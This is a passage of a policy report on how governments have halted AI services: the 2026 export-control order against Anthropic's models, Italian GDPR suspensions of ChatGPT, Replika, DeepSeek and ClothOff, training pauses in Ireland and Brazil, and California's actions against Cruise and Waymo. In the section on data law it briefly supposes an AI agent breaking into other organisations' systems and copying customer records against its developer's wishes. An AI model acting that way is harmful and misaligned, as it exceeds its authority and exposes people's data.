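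Outputs are a more promising basis for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build controlled software for cyberattacks might meet that definition, and the company clearly releases the answer to the user. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify banning all foreign access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards were too weak.

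Remote access to the running model is the hardest part to fit within export control law. BIS has long treated remote use of software as not being an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubt current law covers it.

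Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after the letter became public, is more sceptical. It relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

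Commerce could answer that users can copy a model without seeing inside it through distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make model access one.

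The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because BIS expressly excluded object code but has written no such exclusion for AI models. The essay's objection to the theory about outputs is stronger, because Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help produce. A narrower order against specified kinds of cyber assistance would have been easier to defend. As written, the order rested mainly on treating access as a release, and the objectors have the stronger argument on that point. The essay also considered emergency economic powers and found them an even weaker basis for the order.

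### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction, and who would decide. The members said section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control, and asked whether the department had followed it.

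Kessler said at his hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be the normal practice, but it does not answer the members' point that section 4817 has its own process.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

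Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case produced no ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. Future challenges may also end without a ruling, since Commerce can withdraw an order before a judge reaches the legal question.

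### The order on the six features

| Feature | The June 2026 order | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use, and a technology essential to national security | Weak: Commerce published no evidence and no threshold |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary, acting through BIS | Clear and fast, but with no interagency check |
| Addressee | Anthropic alone | Effective, because the company could shut off all access |
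| Permitted measure | A licence requirement for access by foreign nationals | Poorly fitted: in practice it stopped US users too |
| Hearing | None before the order took effect; talks afterwards | Weak, even if officials had made an earlier informal request |
| Restart | A licence, or a later letter from BIS changing or ending the order | Weak: the letter set no test for lifting the restriction |

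The order's greatest strength was that it had only one company to address. A single letter was enough to take both models offline because that company controlled access to them and neither model's weights had been published.

### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework

President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that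 the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5 the same day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. OpenAI had shared their names with the government and called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider release.

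The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

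The framework excludes open models and states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. It therefore does not cover the models that would be hardest to halt with a later order. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that the framework has no process for public reports of incidents before a model's release, and that companies could not scan or photograph the document.

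The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate four-point commitment with the administration. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

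Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, arguing that a developer can skip the voluntary review but then risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Kessler came close to confirming this when a member of the House committee asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer stays outside the executive order's process, and that companies now know this.

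The executive order disclaims mandatory preclearance, but this gives developers little protection against export controls, because the order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce can therefore keep using those controls without contradicting the order.

Unlike a licensing law, which would make it illegal to release a model without approval, export law lets a developer release first, and Commerce can respond only as far as that law allows. A service that admitted only verified US citizens and permanent residents would probably fall outside the June order. But that restriction is impractical for a company with customers and staff from many countries, and an informal objection from Commerce could delay its launch almost as effectively as a refused licence. The company would also lack the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing statute could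 provide.

Commerce could remove some of this uncertainty without waiting for Congress. BIS has a holding category for newly controlled items, and Mayer Brown suggests using it to publish the technical thresholds that concern the government, so that every developer would know them before a launch. Kessler told the committee he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

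## How have data protection authorities suspended chatbots?

Before a government used export control to take a major chatbot offline, Italy had used another older law to do so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main law on personal data. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered limits on data use that led OpenAI to close ChatGPT to users in Italy for four weeks. The Garante has used the same power against three other AI services. Regulators elsewhere have used data and consumer law to stop companies training AI on certain data, to halt downloads and to have finished models deleted.

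### How a data law can stop a service

The GDPR regulates "processing", which means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, such as collecting, storing or analysing it. Article 58(2)(f) lets a data protection authority limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. The authority can do this over a breach of the data rules, without showing that a product is unsafe.

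A chatbot cannot work without processing personal data, because it handles users' account details and whatever they type, which is often about themselves or someone they know. A company barred from processing the personal data of people in Italy therefore cannot lawfully answer them. Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, stressed that the ChatGPT order limited data processing and did not itself block the service. But Il Foglio (2023) observed that in practice the order meant ChatGPT could no longer be accessible from Italy.

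Which authority can act depends on where the company is based. If it has a main establishment in an EU country, that country's authority leads on its cross-border processing, under an arrangement called the one-stop shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on many of the largest technology companies. If a company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act for its own territory.

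Article 66 makes an exception when an authority that is not in the lead sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. That authority can adopt provisional measures at once, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must make within two weeks. Norway's authority used Article 66 in July 2023 to restrict Meta's targeted advertising, and the Board had the ban extended across the European Economic Area that October.

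The Garante did not need Article 66 for its orders against AI services, because none of the companies had a recognised lead authority in the EU at the time. It issued the first two under an Italian urgency rule that lets its president sign an order alone if the matter cannot wait for a meeting of its four-member panel. The order loses all effect unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days.

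### Replika, February 2023

The first order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), concerned Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or romantic partner. Journalists had reported on tests in which it gave children unsuitable replies. The Garante found that Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were minors. The privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data. The company also had none of the legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. It could not rely on a contract with its younger users because Italian law does not let children make such contracts.

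The order took effect when Luka, the US company that runs Replika, received it. Luka faced a fine and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. It promptly blocked access from Italy through the app and the website.

Getting the order lifted took much longer. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka asked for this in March and again in April, and attended a hearing at the end of May. On 22 June, twenty weeks after issuing the order, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, including an age check at registration and a waiting period to stop children the app had refused from immediately entering a different birth date. The Garante later fined Luka €5 million and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained the model, according to the Garante's press release *AI* (2025). Luka challenged the fine in court.

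### ChatGPT, March 2023

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later, the Garante's president signed an urgent order against OpenAI on the grounds that the company had not told people how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for using that data.

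In an online discussion with Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent to wait for a panel meeting. This was a fair criticism, because the president saved little time by acting alone. The panel met and ratified the order nine days after the president signed it.

OpenAI blocked users in Italy within about a day and told the Garante it would cooperate, a response that IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, also describes. Its managers met the panel by video on 5 April. On 11 April, the Garante set nine conditions, which it published in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the order would be suspended as soon as it did. Those seven required OpenAI to:

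- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its algorithms, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people in Italy object to this use, whether or not they were users;
- let them correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show the notice to users before they registered or returned;
- stop relying on a contract as its legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
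- give users an easy way to object to training on their own data, if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions were a public information campaign, due by 15 May, and a plan for stronger age verification, due by 31 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and added a form for opting out of the use of personal data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

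The order applied to the data of everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details were in the training data. OpenAI kept running the same model outside Italy, and none of the conditions required it to retrain the model. The Garante in effect accepted a block on Italian users as compliance. It also gave OpenAI a list of fixes with deadlines, whereas Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no criteria for lifting the restriction.

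### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. On 28 January 2025, it asked the two companies behind the service for information. They replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to them, that they had no plans to enter the Italian market and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked and registered users could still log in.

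The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), issued on 30 January, took effect on receipt. The Garante found that the companies had not properly answered its questions, had no representative in the EU and published a privacy policy only in English that gave no clear legal basis for each use of data. It also objected to their storing users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. The Garante called the limitation "definitive", although its inquiry was still open, and set no conditions for return.

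The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban bound only the two companies, unlike the blocks that some governments later placed on the chatbot Grok over sexualised images. It also covered only the DeepSeek service. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, so an Italian firm can run a copy on its own servers without using the service.

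### ClothOff, October 2025

ClothOff is a website that turns photographs of people into fake nude images. The Garante opened its inquiry on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and on 1 October issued an urgent order to a company in the British Virgin Islands, with immediate effect for users in Italy.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) describes three grounds for the block. The company did not effectively stop minors from using the service or users from uploading photographs of children. It lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people pictured, including biometric data. Its watermark, the word "Fake", was barely visible and easy to remove.

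It is unclear how the company responded. In its *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2025), the Garante then formally warned users of AI tools that make deepfakes from real people's voices or images. The Garante could act against ClothOff more than a year before the AI Act's own ban on such systems began to apply, because the images contained personal data.

### The fine on OpenAI and the limits of national action

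The inquiry into ChatGPT ended with the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which fined OpenAI €15 million and required it to run a six-month public information campaign. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision. The court considered only whether the Garante had the authority to decide, not whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

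OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised on 15 February 2024. The Garante had sent the continuing breaches to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended before that date. The court held that every case still open on that date should have gone to Ireland. It reasoned that the authority to decide a case should not depend on a disputed judgment about whether each breach had ended. The day after the ruling, the Garante said it could not yet assess whether to appeal.

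*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the ruling because the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there. It warns that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could defeat every pending fine by opening an EU office shortly before a decision. The court's rule is easier to apply, but the critics are right that it could leave no authority able to punish some past breaches.

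The ruling matters less for halt orders, which concern ongoing processing. The lead authority can stop such processing, and the court named Article 66 as a case in which other authorities may still act. But it is now much harder for a single national authority to stop a company with a recognised EU base. To suspend ChatGPT today, the Garante would probably have to persuade the Irish authority or use Article 66, which limits measures to three months. DeepSeek could also argue that its "definitive" ban was only an interim step in an open inquiry, and that the inquiry should move to the lead authority if DeepSeek opened an EU office.

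The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the annulled fine was the only final decision by any European authority on ChatGPT's launch. The temporary ban achieved more, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

### Stopping training in Ireland and Brazil

In August 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission applied urgently to the High Court to stop X from using European users' public posts to train Grok. Irish law lets the regulator ask the court to suspend or prohibit processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. X agreed to stop using the posts while the case was pending and made the commitment permanent in September, which ended the case without a ruling. This was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

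Two months earlier, the Irish regulator had persuaded Meta, without going to court, to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details from the data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) continued to rely on persuasion in 2026. At its request, X paused AI training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that agents can read. The DPC had told them that such training breaches the GDPR.

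On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed the company to train generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. It gave Meta five working days to show that it had complied and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais if it did not. The ANPD said that Meta lacked an adequate legal basis, gave users unclear information, made it hard for them to object and created risks for children. Later that month, Meta also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, although the order covered only training. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and exclude the data of minors.

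These interventions applied to training, which the AI Act largely does not regulate, but they only stopped the use of particular data. X and Meta could keep training their models on all other data, so this power would slow a determined developer only if the forbidden data were hard to replace.

### Pausing downloads in South Korea

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, took a milder approach to DeepSeek than the Garante. It recommended that the company suspend new downloads while bringing the app into line with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using it, and the website stayed available.

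The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. DeepSeek had paused them on the regulator's recommendation, not strictly under a halt order, so the regulator did not need to prove a breach first. The drawback was that existing users kept sending their data to DeepSeek throughout.

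### Deleting a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and required companies to destroy models, relying mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021, it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the FTC imposed a similar duty on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

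Deletion is more lasting than any suspension, because the company cannot restart the model and has to build a new one from lawful data. It is also slow, as these orders came out of investigations and negotiated settlements long after the companies had collected the data. Even if it were faster, deletion would be a poor first response to an emergency because it destroys evidence.

The FTC's cases involved fairly small, specialised systems. A developer told to delete a frontier model because of a fraction of its training data would almost certainly fight the order as disproportionate. European authorities could face the same argument. The European Data Protection Board accepted in a December 2024 opinion that these authorities may order an unlawfully trained model to be erased, but any such order must be proportionate.

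The routes differ most in who decides and in what allows the company to resume.

| Feature | Italian orders | Irish court action | Brazilian order | Korean suspension | FTC deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the GDPR | An urgent need to protect data rights | Risk of serious harm that is hard to repair | Doubts about compliance with privacy law | An unfair or deceptive practice, or misuse of children's data |
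| Decision-maker | Data protection authority | High Court, at the authority's request | Data protection authority | The company, on the authority's advice | FTC or a court, usually by settlement |
| Addressee | The company running the service | X | Meta | DeepSeek | The company that built the model |
| Permitted measure | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | Stop using certain data | Stop training on Brazilians' data | Stop new downloads | Delete data and models |
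| Hearing | Mostly after the order | Before the court decides | After the order | Talks beforehand | Before a settlement or ruling |
| Restart | Listed conditions for Replika and ChatGPT; none for DeepSeek | None: X's commitment is permanent | An accepted compliance plan | Improved privacy practices | None for the deleted model |

### Can data law deal with catastrophic risk?

Data protection authorities have acted within days, but on grounds that have little to do with catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gave expert help with a cyberattack could meet all nine of the conditions the Garante set for ChatGPT. If an authority used a privacy breach as a pretext for stopping a dangerous model, the company could fix its privacy notice and demand to resume without removing the dangerous capability. A court might also strike down the order as disproportionate to the privacy problem.

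Data protection law could apply to more AI emergencies than the orders so far suggest. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure, so an authority might have grounds to act if an AI agent broke into other organisations' systems and copied their customer records. The authority would still have to show that the agent's developer was legally responsible for that data, and that responsibility is uncertain if the agent acted against the developer's wishes. The law would be much less useful against a model that helped someone design a biological weapon, because the danger would not involve personal data.

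A stronger reply is that the speed of these orders did not depend on their grounds. The Garante already had staff, the power to issue orders that took effect on receipt, and penalties that companies took seriously. A law triggered by dangerous capabilities could use the same procedure. Until such a law exists, a data protection authority could sometimes, if it can find a breach of data law, stop a chatbot in its own country during the months that the AI Office may take to decide whether to act.

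## How have regulators taken driverless cars off the road?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop an AI system because it is dangerous, whereas a data protection authority has to find a breach of data law. A company needs a DMV permit to run driverless cars on public roads in the state, and the DMV can suspend the permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk. In October 2023 it did this to Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies instead on recalls. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update, often one the company has already installed.

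### The Cruise crash and what the company disclosed

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. As a safety measure, the software was meant to move the car out of traffic after a collision.

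Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next, and Cruise published the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. At 11:30 a.m., Cruise staff showed DMV officials a video of the crash but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman.

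The DMV maintains that the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, but most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said they had played the full 45 seconds, despite a poor internet connection. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably did play the full video, but that officials may well have missed the dragging. It found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them, although two employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

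Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) adds that the firm wrote almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. The firm's main finding, that Cruise knew about the dragging and left officials to spot it themselves, is still credible because it damages the firm's own clients.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name. NHTSA had received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise on 3 October. The DMV requested a full recording on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed DMV officials a different edit, without the camera angles that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. It uploaded the 45-second video only when they insisted.

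### The suspension of 24 October

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, two for each permit:

- **Public service:** the cars' performance showed that they were not safe for the public.
- **Public service:** Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
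- **Driverless testing:** an act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- **Driverless testing:** Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

The department did not have to prove that the cars were defective. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its order on the testing permit that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. It treated that doubt as enough to suspend the permit until it could decide whether the cars were safe. It also treated Cruise's failure to mention the pullover as a danger in itself, because the omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars.

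Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. The police could impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended permit. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could resume. It could still test cars with a safety driver.

The dragging was a safety failure whether or not Cruise reported it, so the DMV could have suspended the permits even if the company had been frank. Quinn Emanuel's view that the suspension was a "self-inflicted wound" caused by Cruise's approach to its regulators is therefore only partly convincing.

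The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

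The fines were small by comparison. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers in May 2024 but never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension was also a cause, because it had kept Cruise's driverless service off the road for almost fourteen months while its rival Waymo, owned by Alphabet, expanded.

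### How a federal recall differs

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no operating permit to suspend. It can order a recall only if it finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard. It must first investigate, announce an initial decision and let the manufacturer respond. The manufacturer can then contest the final decision in court.

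A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. Most recalls start this way, often while the agency is investigating, because this lets the company avoid a public fight and possible penalties.

How quickly a company recalls its cars after an investigation opens depends heavily on the pressure it is under. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians on 16 October 2023, after receiving crash reports that companies must file under a standing order. Cruise filed its recall of 950 vehicles three weeks later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the agency had opened another investigation, into sudden braking by Cruise cars, in December 2022, but Cruise did not file the resulting recall of 1,194 vehicles until August 2024.

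| Feature | California permit suspension | Federal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable risk, unsafe performance or misrepresentation | A safety defect or breach of a safety standard |
| Decision-maker | DMV | Usually the manufacturer; otherwise NHTSA |
| Addressee | The permit holder | The manufacturer |
| Permitted measure | Stop driverless operation in California | Notify owners and provide a remedy |
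| Hearing | After the suspension, on request | Before NHTSA can order a recall |
| Restart | Proof that the company has corrected the deficiencies | Usually not needed, because the vehicles stay in use |

### Recalls by software update

A vehicle recall in the United States can leave the vehicle with its owner. If the fault is in the software, the company writes and tests a new version and sends it wirelessly to the cars. It also reports the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy to NHTSA. A robotaxi company owns its whole fleet, so it can install the update without waiting for customers to act. NHTSA (2023) recorded that Cruise had updated its supervised test cars this way and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

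| Recall filed | Company | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tesla | 362,758 | Driver-assistance software could break traffic rules at junctions |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Cars could pull over after a crash when they should stay still |
| December 2023 | Tesla | About 2 million | Too few safeguards against inattentive drivers |
| August 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Unexpected hard braking |
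| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Cars could pass stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Cars could enter freeway construction zones |

Waymo had also filed smaller recalls of 444 vehicles in February 2024, 672 that June and 1,212 in May 2025. In the school-bus case, its cars would stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after an incident in Atlanta. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November but did not file the recall until 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) confirms that every affected car already had the new software, so the filing did not change how the cars drove.

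Waymo's software update may not have solved the problem either. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five came after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least three came after Waymo had finished installing the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA demanded more information by 20 January, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

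Tesla's recalls covered far more vehicles, but they were customers' cars with driver-assistance software, which requires a human to stay in charge. NHTSA had been investigating Tesla's Autopilot for more than two years when the company filed its December 2023 recall. The recall updated the software to add warnings and checks on the driver's attention, and owners could keep using Autopilot. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked, because crashes had continued in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

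An open federal investigation does not stop a robotaxi service. Bode (2026) reported in September that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had broken federal safety rules by deploying its Cybercab robotaxis in Austin.

### Why California could act so quickly

The DMV's power over Cruise came mostly from the permit. After the DMV suspended the permit, Cruise had to show that its cars were safe before running them without drivers again. No US authority can do the same to a chatbot, because developers do not need a general permit to offer one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to impose a new licence requirement on Anthropic before it could withhold a licence.

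The DMV also needed to know what had happened. A crash on a city street has witnesses, and Cruise also had to report it to NHTSA. The DMV could therefore compare Cruise's account with what NHTSA knew, and demand the recording when the two did not match. If an AI model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, there may be no outside witness and no second agency with a copy of the evidence.

### The case against suspending a whole fleet

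Cruise had grounds to argue that the suspension went too far. The crash was the first in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving, and the police found the human driver most at fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur as often as once every 10 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking them all off the road could cause crashes they would have avoided.

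Pony.ai's experience supports the case for narrower measures. California took away the company's driverless permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that small rounding errors had shut down the driving system. Pony.ai fixed the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the fix as sufficient for the three affected vehicles. The DMV did not reinstate the permit until late 2022, and it required a safety driver.

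The argument is weaker for Cruise. All of its driverless cars could make the same mistake, so shrinking the fleet would have reduced the number of crashes without making the cars safer. Aviation regulators ground whole aircraft types for a similar reason. The DMV also had reason to distrust the company's assurances. It still allowed tests with a safety driver, which gave Cruise a way to gather evidence that its cars had improved.

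A regulator may also hesitate to act when its only powers are drastic. In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet instead. The crash that led the DMV to suspend the permits happened less than two months later.

### The narrower powers of 2026

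California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed and hours, as well as the weather its cars can drive in. It can also require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that would justify revoking a permit.

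Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices carry no set penalty. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour, which would help it check a company's account sooner.

Local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Making the cars leave is safer than switching them off. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and a dispatcher trying to get cars moved was on hold for 53 minutes.

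California's DMV has restricted Waymo's use of freeways. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

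On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that an earlier restriction and corrective measures had followed incidents in May. Waymo said the incidents in construction zones in November had caused no collisions or injuries.

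Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order barred Waymo from freeways only in California. Waymo went further than the state required, as Cruise had in 2023, and paused freeway rides in every market. It could keep running on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. The restriction became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

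## What do aircraft groundings, clinical holds and reactor shutdowns show?

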